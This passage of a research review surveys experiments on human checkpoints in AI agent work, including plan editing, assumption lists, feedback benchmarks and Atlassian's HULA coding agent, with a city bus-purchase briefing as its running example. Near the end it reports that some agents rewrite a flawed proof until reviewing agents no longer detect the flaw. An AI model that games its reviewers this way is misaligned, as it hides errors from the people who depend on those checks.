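Some decline in the last three rows was inevitable once people started editing, because those plans already had the top grade. The credit card and repair plans had room to improve but didn't. Only the currency exchange plan got better. It had put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Splitting the step would have fixed this, and the tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions. Across all six tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times.

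The trip to Japan went wrong for a different reason. The plan was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Among people who could correct the agent's actions, 22% to 23% got a suitable trip, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. Nobody could have caught this mistake by reading the plan, because the agent made the mistake later. Likewise, the city can't catch an assumption by reading the plan if the agent makes that assumption only when it builds the cost table.

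Over all six tasks, the agent's results were correct 54% of the time with nobody involved, 47% when people could edit only the plan, 53% when they could correct only the actions, and 56% when they could do both. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but involvement was followed by better results on some tasks and worse results on others. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own but only 75% of the time when people edited the plan and then let it run.

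The plan's grade mattered most at the bottom of the scale. The agent produced correct results from 1.8% of plans graded 1 or 2, 59% of those graded 3 or 4, and 67% of those graded 5. The comparison is rough because the grades partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Still, it suggests that a reviewer should look for faults that would stop the plan from working rather than tidy the rest. For the bus briefing, the reviewer would ask where the service life figure will come from before considering the order of the chapters.

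### What people trusted

Before the agent carried out a plan, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. The score for a task is the share of participants whose answers were calibrated.

The scores ran from 0.75 to 0.97 on the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones. Participants may have scored well on the sound plans simply because they trusted nearly every plan, not because they could recognise sound ones. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's original plans would score 1 on three tasks and 0 on the other three, for an average of 0.50. The four groups averaged 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, so their trust distinguished good plans from bad no better than automatic approval would.

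The measure is a little unfair to participants because it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake. That plan was graded 3, yet the agent paid the bill correctly 78% of the time when left alone. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unless somebody changed it. Only 11% to 20% of the people who couldn't edit that plan distrusted it.

The researchers had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does for programmers. Editing didn't improve their calibration on any task, and it made calibration worse on the alarm task. The participants weren't especially careless, since the researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly poor plans, and they paid a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

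Trust in a sound plan is also a poor guide to the outcome. Most people rightly trusted the plan for the trip to Japan. After the agent had finished, the researchers asked whether people trusted its execution, and only 28% to 42% of the answers matched the actual result. An approved outline is therefore no reason for the transport director to read the cost table less carefully.

"Do you trust this plan?" is also a poor question to ask the fleet manager. "The plan takes the service life from a federal website. Do you have a better source?" is easier to answer well, because it is about something the fleet manager knows. This advice is an inference from how badly the general question worked, since He, Demartini and Gadiraju didn't test specific questions like this one.

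### Assumptions that people can edit

An older experiment tested something closer to the city's assumption list. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. In 36 of their 301 prompts, people corrected an assumption the AI had made, which they had often had to work out from the code. The researchers then built two tools, running on GPT-4 Turbo, that display the assumptions and let people edit them.

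The first tool, Phasewise, handles the whole task in three phases. It starts by listing the data columns it identifies as relevant, its assumptions about each one, such as the units or format, and its assumptions about what the answer should look like. Once the user has corrected these, it writes a plan, which the user can also edit. It then writes and runs the code. In the bus briefing, this would be like giving the fleet manager every assumption on the first day.

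Stepwise divides the task into smaller goals, such as cleaning one column. For each goal, it shows only the assumptions and actions required, and the user edits them before the tool runs the code for that goal. It then proposes the next goal. With this approach, the fleet manager would see the service life when the agent was about to use it in the cost table. The agent could also present assumptions that it hadn't recognised on the first day.

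The experiment compared both tools with an ordinary chat version, which solved the whole task at once and took corrections as follow-up messages. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each of the three. One task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, but the ratings needed cleaning and the brand appeared under several names. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that each contained two such problems, and they confirmed that the AI failed every time without help.

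Participants felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise, and found it easier to check the work and fix mistakes. Completion times and success rates did not differ reliably. The times are approximate because participants described their thoughts aloud as they worked.

The success rates are even less informative. Participants solved 101 of the 108 tasks, but only after a researcher had checked their answers and given hints about anything they had missed. A better measure is how often they said they had finished while a fault remained. They did so in 13 of 36 tasks with the chat version, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. This order favors staging, but a gap of five tasks among 18 people could easily be chance.

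Participants' comments help explain what the tools changed. One said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas they had tended to go along with the fixed ones. Another went directly to a trap because Phasewise showed a column summary that listed "Unknown" as a genre of television drama. A bare list of assumptions might not have revealed the problem. The fleet manager would likewise spot the wrong service life more easily if the list showed the ages at which the city had retired its last 20 buses.

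Other comments were less encouraging. One person felt less need to validate the work after inspecting each step, so a requirement missing from every step could go unnoticed. Several people disliked Stepwise because they couldn't see what was coming next. An outline would solve that problem for the briefing, even if the agent didn't show some assumptions until it needed them.

Some participants also avoided correcting early assumptions because a correction made the tool rebuild everything below it and discard their later edits. They would have preferred the tool to highlight the parts that were no longer valid. This is a practical reason to keep the dependency records that the Rosens propose.

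### Correcting part of a plan or all of it

When a reviewer finds a fault in a plan, the agent can revise the faulty part or reconsider the whole plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with AMBIPOM, which displays a plan as a diagram of linked steps. Each step goes to a specialised agent, such as one that searches the web or does arithmetic. Users can give global feedback, after which a language model rewrites the entire plan, or targeted feedback, after which it rewrites only the steps they selected. They can also edit the diagram themselves or have the model split or merge steps.

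Thirteen people from one industry laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily, each corrected and ran eight plans for answering questions such as how many chapters a Harry Potter book has on average and how far apart two basketball players were born. They used the full system for four plans and a basic version, with only global feedback and simple edits, for the other four. Participants got 37 of 52 answers right with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the full one, and took just over eight minutes per question with either. Editing the diagram took less mental effort with the full version, but there was no sign that the extra tools led to better plans.

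Participants found global feedback easy to give but risky. One compared it to rolling dice because the model might change things they wanted to keep. Manual edits took more work but did exactly what participants intended. Most participants combined the two, asking the model for a broad change and then fixing the details themselves.

In a separate test without participants, the researchers measured how well a model follows each kind of feedback. They started with 200 sound plans and damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 broken ones. The model then received an instruction describing the repair. For one set of mathematical problems, the researchers also ran the repaired plans to see whether they gave the right answer:

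| Repair | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model rewrites and sees only the selected part | Model rewrites the selected part but sees the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |

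Targeted feedback worked about as well as global feedback for correcting a description, and it left all the other steps unchanged. It did badly when the repair affected how the steps fit together. Letting the model see the whole plan helped, but targeted feedback still did worse than global feedback on these repairs. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the global instructions identified steps by number while the targeted ones referred only to the selected region.

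For the bus briefing, the reviewer can correct "use the federal minimum" to "use the city's retirement records" within one step. But adding the option to lease buses affects the cost table, the ranking and the recommendation, so the agent should reconsider the whole plan and show the reviewer what else it changed. In this test, global feedback left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every kind of repair, though that could still mean one unwanted change in a 40-step plan.

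Participants also checked less carefully as their sessions went on, which lasted from 70 minutes to nearly three hours. They examined intermediate results closely at first, but as they tired, they accepted answers that looked plausible. Over the same period, they came to trust the model's edits more. These observations come from 13 people doing one task after another, so they don't show how quickly the fleet manager's attention would fade over reviews spread across two weeks. But they are a reason not to schedule all four reviews of the briefing for a single afternoon, with the 20-page draft at the end.

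### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the agent's work needed correcting more often in some than in others. Zhou and colleagues planted an error in every pair of runs they compared, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues made sure the AI always failed without help, so people in those studies never started with sound work that they could make worse. Half of the plans that He, Demartini and Gadiraju used were already perfect, and much of the harm from editing occurred in those plans. As the city's agent improves, the fleet manager will more often review work that needs no correction. They should then feel free to approve a list unchanged, and should have a reason for each change they make.

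A checkpoint helps if it comes after the agent makes a mistake but before much else depends on it. Reviewing the plan gave people a chance to fix the currency exchange but not the trip to Japan, and when the mistake came late in Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the earlier checks wasted time. Nobody knows in advance where the bus briefing will go wrong, so the city can't expect every job to get the 29% saving seen with early errors.

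The reviewers in these experiments also relied on different kinds of knowledge. The shoppers had a list to compare with the cart, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants could read the code. The people editing plans for currency exchanges and alarms had to learn an unfamiliar format in a short tutorial, and they may have broken some plans because they misunderstood it. Unlike the fleet manager, who knows the city's buses, none of these people had important information that was missing from the task. The experiments may therefore understate what a well-chosen reviewer can add.

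The most favourable findings are about how people felt. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred checking at the end. Most said the checkpoints didn't disrupt their work. They gave these opinions just after meeting an error in six runs out of seven. He, Demartini and Gadiraju's participants found editing plans more mentally demanding and frustrating, and it didn't reliably improve their results. Feeling in control didn't guarantee better work in the other two experiments either. If the transport director says the new review process is reassuring, the city should still count how many serious errors it catches.

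People can also misjudge where they need checkpoints. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for buying groceries. Many others also considered shopping trivial, although agents often failed at it. The fleet manager might likewise accept the service life without checking it because it looks like a routine fact, and read only the discussion of air quality carefully.

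Finally, the researchers set the criteria for success in all four experiments. A researcher with a reference outline might mark a plan down because the transport director moved the section on depots to the front, even though the director is entitled to prefer that order. But if the director changes the buses' service life to 20 years because the number feels right, the edit damages a sound plan, which is the kind of harm the experiment measured.

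## Benchmark tests of feedback at different stages

Testing feedback on long research reports with real reviewers would be slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. An agent does the same task twice, once alone and once with chances to consult the simulated user, and the researchers score both reports against a target. They can repeat this hundreds of times under the same conditions. But unlike a real reviewer, the simulated user never gets tired or rushes an approval to get back to other work.

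### How IDRBench works

Feng and colleagues built IDRBench from 100 research requests in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese, each paired with a finished report. Many of the requests were so detailed that an agent would have had little to ask about, so the researchers had a model shorten them by 10% to 90% but left the reports unchanged. If the city's request had been included, it might have been cut to "Should we buy electric buses?", while the report still covered the depots and the night routes.

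The agent can question the user once during planning, up to three times during research and once before writing. Each time, it decides whether an answer would be worth the interruption and, if so, asks one or two questions. GPT-5.1 plays the user. It can see the finished report but is told to answer only what the agent asked, in general terms, without revealing the report's content. Another model classified about 98% of the answers as statements of preference and 2% as revealing specific content.

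The benchmark's alignment score is the average of five measures on a scale of 0 to 100. One compares the overall meaning of the agent's report with that of the finished report. Three are based on close matches between the two reports' sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks of text. For the fifth, a model rates how well the agent covered between 8 and 20 topics from the original, detailed request.

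### How much the feedback helped

All seven models did better with feedback, by an average of 6.39 points:

| Model | Score alone | Score with feedback | Exchanges used, out of 5 | Tasks with a lower score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 1.3 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 3.4 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 2.7 | 23 |
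| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 1.1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 3.1 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 4.6 | 6 |

The models that scored lowest when working alone tended to gain the most, partly because they had more room to improve. Models that asked more often didn't reliably gain more. Grok gained eight points from about one exchange per task, while Qwen3 gained fewer than six points from three exchanges per task.

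Across all the models and tasks, the score rose by more than half a point in 74.4% of cases and fell by more than half a point in 19.9%. Some of the rises are probably due to chance, and some of the falls may be too, because an agent that does the same task twice without feedback will also write two different reports. The benchmark doesn't separate that variation from the effect of the feedback. The average change is more dependable, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 7.8 points that accounts for the choice of tasks.

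Feedback also raised the computing cost of a report, from $0.99 to $2.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by a few cents or tens of cents for most other models. The transport director's time would cost far more, but a benchmark with a simulated user can't measure that cost.

### What the score leaves out

Alignment measures agreement with one acceptable report, not correctness. If that report assumed that buses last 12 years, an agent that correctly used 15 would get no credit for it. Even if the report said 15, a similarity measure would probably count "the buses last 12 years" as a match, because only the number differs. The simulated user also answers from the report used for scoring, so a useful answer will nearly always bring the agent's work closer to that report, which makes a rise in the average score unsurprising.

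The agents also ask questions instead of submitting finished parts of their work, so the simulated user can't object to anything in an outline or a cost table. IDRBench therefore shows that letting people state their preferences during the work helps, but it is only indirect evidence for checkpoints, where people review the work itself.

In a test of the simulated user, two people answered Gemini's questions on ten of the tasks. The average score was 71.3 with no feedback, 76.8 with answers from the people and 78.4 with answers from the model. The people's answers raised the score about three-quarters as much as the model's did. The sample is small, so that fraction could easily be wrong, but the benefit doesn't seem to depend on having a model as the user.

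### Which stage benefits most

For 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues also limited the feedback to a single stage:

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| During planning only | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During research only | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing only | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Feedback during planning helped both models more than feedback at any other single stage, even though planning allowed one exchange and research allowed three. For Gemini, planning led research by only half a point, too little to mean much on 30 tasks. Both models gained least from an exchange just before writing. That makes sense, because an answer during planning can change every later search, while an answer just before writing mostly affects how the agent uses the material it already has. Zhou and colleagues' participants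 likewise saved the most time when they caught an early error at a checkpoint.

Later exchanges helped some models more than others. Planning alone gave Llama nine-tenths of its full gain but Gemini less than half. If the transport director has time for only one exchange, it should be about the plan. With a stronger model, a second exchange after some results are in may add as much as the first.

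### A rule for when to pause

The agents in IDRBench used their own judgement about when to ask. Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, replaced that judgement with a calculation. Their system, SteER, divides a question into several lines of research and divides each of those again. Before it follows a set of branches, it estimates which ones the user would drop if asked. The gain from pausing is the cost of researching those branches minus the value they would have added to the report. SteER pauses if the gain is greater than the cost of interrupting the user:

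cost of a pause = base cost × (1 + earlier pauses in this line of research / pauses the user will tolerate there)

Suppose the base cost is 0.7 and the director will tolerate three pauses, which SteER spreads evenly over three main lines of research. The first pause in any line costs 0.7 and the next costs 1.4. The agent is about to research hydrogen buses (cost 0.8, estimated value 0.2) and trolleybuses (cost 0.7, estimated value 0.3), and expects the director to drop both. The gain from asking is (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.7 − 0.3), or 1.0. This is more than the cost of a first pause but less than that of a second, so the agent should ask the director only if it has not yet paused in that line.

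The calculation counts only the work that a pause would avoid. SteER lets users suggest new directions, but the rule doesn't count the value of those suggestions or of corrected facts. It would leave out the benefit of the fleet manager correcting the buses' lifespan to 15 years, because that correction doesn't remove a branch. The city could use a rule like this for optional questions about scope, but it should review the assumption list regardless of the rule's result.

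Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 requests, each with a simulated user and a checklist of five to eight topics the user would want covered. SteER started with one sentence about the user and learned the rest by asking. Its reports scored 85.7 out of 100 for covering the checklist. The best competing system scored 79.5, although it had the full description of the user from the start. But the simulated user chose directions with help from the same checklist the judge used for scoring, which gave SteER an advantage. SteER was barely ahead, 86.5 to 86.1, on how well the reports stuck to the user's topics.

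A language model allowed to decide when to pause went far over the budget of three pauses, while the rule stayed within it on average once the base cost was 0.4 or more. More pauses produced reports that fitted the user better, but each extra pause improved the fit less than the one before.

Twelve graduate students then compared SteER's reports with those of two other systems, making 58 judgements in all. They preferred SteER's for fit in 86% to 90% of cases, depending on the competitor, and for focus in about 83%. They judged on behalf of an invented user and saw only the finished reports, so their preferences don't reflect the experience of being interrupted.

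### Which changes people want

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback with real users, 19 computer science researchers who worked with a research agent over five weeks. Each picked about 50 questions that other people had asked an earlier version of the tool. For each question, a model proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers ticked the ones they wanted and gave their reasons. The agent then wrote the report, and the researchers judged whether it had carried out the actions they chose. Choosing from proposed actions resembles reviewing a plan much more than answering an agent's questions does.

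People accepted about 80% of proposals to summarise key points and 77% of proposals to compare things, but only 49% of proposals to draw connections with other fields. They usually rejected an action because it would have made the report too narrow or too broad, or taken it towards something they didn't need. The agent was better at carrying out chosen actions than the models were at proposing ones people wanted, so it may be more useful for a person to review the plan than to check that the agent followed it.

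If a model could predict these choices, the director could skip the review. Balepur and colleagues tested this using a score where random guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. GPT-5 scored 0.61 when given examples of all the researchers' choices, and 0.68 when given only past choices by the person it was predicting. When given rules the researchers had written to describe their own preferences, it scored 0.60, no better than with everyone's choices.

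People can't predict their own choices very well either. Five months later, 18 of the researchers went back to four of their questions and chose again. Their new choices matched the old ones with a score of 0.67. One researcher had first asked for basic definitions in a report about detecting falls, because the readers would need them. The second time, the researcher imagined being the only reader and already knew what a fall was.

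An approval depends on what the person wants the work for, so the agent should record that purpose with it. Next year, the instruction "explain depot charging" might not make sense without its reason, "because the council members are new to it." Past choices are useful for making suggestions. When a model based its proposals on a researcher's earlier choices, the researcher accepted 86% of them, compared with 82% when it used the question alone. But past choices are a poor substitute for asking again, and accepting an action shows only that someone wanted it, not that it made the report more accurate.

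### When mistakes stay in the conversation

Each checkpoint also adds to the agent's context, the text it works from. By the fourth stage, the context may hold a discarded outline, two cost tables and a long discussion of why the first table was wrong.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how earlier mistakes affect a model. They gave it a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly every model got the first total right, but within 15 turns, even the best of the seven models in this test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

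To find out why, they edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They then checked whether the model correctly added the next number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more mistakes in the history, the more often the models got the new addition wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns, but earlier mistakes made them less accurate too.

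In the bus briefing, correct arithmetic carries the 12 years from the table to the recommendation, but here the old mistakes lead to new and unrelated ones. Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked similar, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

Models that reason before answering may avoid the problem. The Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. An old mistake in the context probably won't make an agent built on such a model more likely to make new ones. But if the approved table wrongly gives the service life as 12, the agent will still multiply by 12.

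The researchers tried telling models to recheck their earlier totals, but this was not a reliable fix. Some models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while others made mistakes as they rechecked. Removing all but the most recent turns helped more. That is easy with a running total, because only the latest total matters, but an agent working on a briefing may need on the last day something the fleet manager said on the first.

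### When instructions arrive in pieces

A staged process also gives the agent its instructions gradually, which models handle badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and summarising documents, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Over more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, the average score was 39% lower than when the model had the whole instruction at the start.

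Splitting the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself. When the models got all the pieces in one message, they scored 95% as well as with the original instruction. They did worse when the pieces came in separate messages because they tended to give a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then hold on to that answer as new information arrived. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, so the reasoning that helped with running totals didn't help here.

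These results are consistent with IDRBench, where models improved when they learned more along the way. Feng and colleagues compared late information with none, while Laban and colleagues compared it with the same information given at the start. Late information is therefore better than none, but not as good as having it from the start. The city should put everything it already knows into the first request, including how long it keeps its buses, and save the checkpoints for what it can't know until the agent has found something.

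The loss in staged work is probably smaller than 39%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users in this experiment were passive and didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas the main purpose of a checkpoint is to correct them. Laban and colleagues also found no loss when two models translated a document a couple of sentences at a time, because each part could be finished without knowing the rest. Writing a section on depots from an approved outline is a bit like that, but changing the service life alters work the agent has already done. The newest models in the experiment date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may cope better.

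### When the goal changes midway

Sometimes a person changes the question, rather than just adding a detail, while the agent is still searching. In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that small search agents often look up the right evidence for the new question and then answer the old one. In one example, the user first asks which team a basketball player belonged to and then, while the agent is working, asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent needs to remember the team but give the number of countries as its answer.

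With ordinary training for search, a three-billion-parameter model answered 11% of such questions correctly, and a newer four-billion-parameter model answered 37%. Including interruptions in the training raised accuracy to 31% and 45%. These models are much smaller than the ones in commercial research agents, and the advantage of the special training shrank as the models got bigger, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the city's agent would perform.

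A completed answer to the earlier question did more damage when left in the context than unfinished reasoning, which did little. If the director decides after the first draft that the council needs a comparison of leasing and buying, the old recommendation is probably the most harmful thing to leave in the agent's context, though the prices the agent collected are still useful.

### A clean brief for each stage

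Laban and colleagues tried to repair the damage by repeating the instructions. These are the average scores for one of the models, GPT-4o, on four of the tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, at the start | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with the earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
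| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Putting the same pieces into a single message with no earlier conversation recovered nearly all of it. In both cases the model had every instruction in its latest message, so most of the remaining 14-point gap presumably comes from the earlier attempts still in its context. The smaller GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. When a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then starting a new conversation with the result. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* also reports recovering much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's input.

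For staged work, this suggests starting each stage in a new session, with one brief that states the decisions people have approved so far. After the finance office has chosen a discount rate, the brief for the draft might look like this:

| Part | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| The council's request | The original wording in full, including the question about night routes |
| The task now | Write the 20-page draft from the approved outline, then stop for review |
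| Readers | Council members who know the routes but not the technology |
| Approved assumptions | Buses last 15 years (fleet manager, from retirement records). Discount future savings at 2% a year (finance office). No battery replacement (transport director, provisional) |
| Findings to use | Diesel is cheaper by just under $4,000 a bus over its life, so the costs are nearly equal. The cost table and its sources are in the project folder |
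| Still open | The price of a replacement battery; whether one charge lasts a full night's service |
| Known trap | Federal pages give 12 years. That is the legal minimum, not how long this city keeps its buses |

The brief leaves out the first cost table, the recommendation to wait and the discussion that led to the correction. People should still be able to find them, but the agent doesn't need them to write the draft. It does need the warning about the 12-year figure, in case a search turns it up again.

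None of these experiments restarted an agent between the stages of a long report, so the evidence for this practice is indirect. One result also suggests that its benefit may be limited. When Thakur and colleagues gave their models all the questions in a chain at the start, accuracy changed by no more than six percentage points in either direction. That list still included the earlier questions, whereas a clean brief would give only the current question and the facts already established. Even so, a clean brief can't make up for a model's difficulty with the task itself.

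Restarting also means the agent loses whatever the brief omits. For example, it may have found in the first week that a manufacturer's quotation excluded chargers, and if nobody wrote that down, the draft could get the price wrong. The agent should save its notes and sources in files that the next session can open. If the agent writes the brief itself, the fleet manager and the finance office should each check their own lines before the new session begins. A "12" in that table would look like an approved decision, and the agent would no longer have the conversation in which the fleet manager corrected it.

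## Records and case reports from deployed agents

Some companies and researchers who use agents in their own work have published counts or accounts of what happened. They have deadlines, unlike simulated users, and have to live with the results, unlike volunteers in an experiment. Their records are good evidence of where people stopped or corrected an agent, but much weaker evidence of whether that improved the work, because they rarely did similar work without checkpoints for comparison.

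### From approved plans to merged code

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a coding agent that the software company Atlassian gave to its own engineers. The engineer picks a task from Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and HULA proposes a list of files to change. After the engineer corrects the list, HULA drafts a plan for each file, which the engineer can edit, send back or approve. HULA then writes the code, and the engineer reviews it. If it looks good, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the main code.

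Atlassian offered HULA to 260 staff in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. Over two months, engineers tried it on 663 tasks:

| Point reached | Tasks | Share of the previous row | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | – | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
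| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Colleagues merged it | 56 | 59% | 8% |

Engineers approved most of HULA's plans, but only 13% of the approved plans ended in merged code. This doesn't show whether approval helped, because HULA wrote no code for the 94 plans without approval, so there is no merge rate to compare with the 13%.

The counts limit how much the approval step could have filtered out. Of the 527 plans, 471 never led to merged code. Even if all 94 unapproved plans would have failed anyway, the engineers stopped only a fifth of those 471 at this step. They filtered out far more at the next checkpoint, where they had code to look at and went no further with 281 of 376 tasks.

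Some of those 281 plans may have been fine, with the fault only in the code. The count of pull requests may also miss cases where engineers moved the code to a separate branch and finished it by hand. Not every unapproved plan was rejected, because the researchers counted anyone who didn't continue as having dropped out. That would include an engineer who went to a meeting and forgot about the plan.

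Approving a doubtful plan may also have been sensible, because HULA wrote the code itself and an engineer could learn more from that code than from rereading the plan.

### What the engineers could see in a plan

Before the rollout, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested HULA without human help on 369 tasks that Atlassian had already completed. On average, it found 30% of the files that needed changing, and its list was exactly right for 15% of the tasks. Yet in their later survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA, 71% agreed that the files it identified were relevant.

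Both results can be true, because a list can contain only relevant files and still leave out most of the ones that matter. Engineers also chose which tasks to give HULA and could add files, so the lists they approved were probably better than those in the test. Missing work did turn up later. In the survey, 67% disagreed that the code fully dealt with the task without human involvement, and 17 people named incomplete changes as a main challenge. Similarly, a fleet manager can find every line of an assumption list reasonable even though important assumptions are missing. Somebody has to ask separately what is missing, which is harder to answer than whether the listed items are right.

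The survey also suggests that some engineers approved plans they didn't agree with. Everyone invited had reached the generated code at least once, so they had approved at least one plan. Only 41% of respondents agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task, and 36% that the changes matched how they would have done it themselves. Engineers who gave up at the planning stage every time weren't invited, and they would probably have been less positive.

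By the time Atlassian published a later post, *Introducing HULA*, engineers had merged about 900 of HULA's pull requests. That shows people kept using it, but it doesn't show whether approval of a plan had become a better guide, because that would require the number of plans behind the 900. *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents* (Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that HULA's success rate on a public set of coding problems rose from 31% to 37%. Those tests score the finished code, so they don't measure whether plan approval became a better guide either.

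### The work of writing things down

Coding tools that start from a written specification are meant to save effort later by requiring more at the beginning. Fourteen HULA users said it took a lot of effort to describe a task in enough detail for the agent, although three liked being pushed to document their work. The Jira tasks in the researchers' test set had a median length of 75 tokens (perhaps 50 or 60 words), compared with 295 in the public set. Atlassian's teams settle many details in meetings and chats, which the agent can't see.

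A city department probably works the same way. Everyone in the depot knows how long the buses last, so nobody writes it in the request. Writing down everything like this in advance could take the fleet manager an hour.

Fourteen people also had trouble revisiting or changing an earlier stage, and engineers often asked for improvements to the workflow, especially the freedom to move between planning and coding. They often found out what was wrong with a plan only when they saw the code. Participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study had a similar problem when a late correction wiped out their other edits. A checkpoint that people can't reopen encourages them to either agonise over the plan or approve it and repair the result by hand.

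Some developers avoid long plans by giving the agent less to do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on large companies' production software usually delegated only small, well-defined tasks. One described tasks that take the agent "a few dozen seconds to a minute". The result of such a small task is as quick to read as a plan would be. The fleet manager could ask only for the average age at which the city retired its last 20 buses, check the answer, and then ask for the cost table. This would catch the 12-year error, but the fleet manager would have to divide up the briefing and reassemble it, which is much of the work the city wanted to delegate.

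Atlassian itself has kept the approval step. Its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes agents that draft plans for people to review and approve. Other agents then compare the finished code with the team's standards and the original plan before a human reviewer sees it.

### Mathematicians who stepped in

Research resembles the bus briefing more than most coding tasks do, because the person often doesn't know at the start what a good answer will look like. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that begins with a conversation about the problem. A coordinating agent writes down the research question and goals, and the mathematician edits and approves them before the work starts. Other agents then pursue the goals in parallel. The mathematician can read partial reports or send new instructions at any time,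 and the coordinator asks for help when the agents get stuck.

Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. One group of agents tried to prove the statement and another tried to disprove it. The system returned its first attempted proof with a warning that a reviewing agent had found a gap. Lackenby read the attempt, saw a clever strategy in it, and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof. He then generalised the result himself and had the system review the new version, and it found two minor faults.

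The most useful deliverable here had failed its review. Lackenby would never have seen the strategy in it if the system had shown him only finished, approved work. The city's agent should likewise keep the ideas it abandons where the transport director can see them. If it drops the idea of leasing buses because it can't find a price, the director may know whom to call for one.

Two other mathematicians gave their input mainly at the start. Gergely Bérczi wrote a note with the background, known methods and hints from his earlier experiments. The system produced proofs of two conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper appeared. Semon Rezchikov supplied papers and discussed the definition of his problem with the system until it was settled. The system's write-up contained a lemma that essentially answered his question. The system also helped him find out quickly that another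 idea was a dead end, and he said he could easily have spent a week on it otherwise.

Zheng and colleagues chose these cases to show what the system can do, and they say that other users found it less effective. Nobody tested the same agents on the same problems without the mathematicians. The system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, compared with 19% for its underlying model. But the researchers ran that test without the opening conversation or any human help, so the gain came from the agents, their tools and the extra computing, not from human checkpoints.

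Zheng and colleagues report that, in rare cases, an agent that can't repair a flawed argument but has to satisfy reviewing agents rewrites the argument until they no longer detect the flaw. People may then find it hard to detect too. They also found that mathematicians tend to take a well-typeset document as a sign of rigour. Both findings are reasons to show a person the early, rough version and the reviewers' objections as well as the version that passed.

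### Two papers their judges rejected

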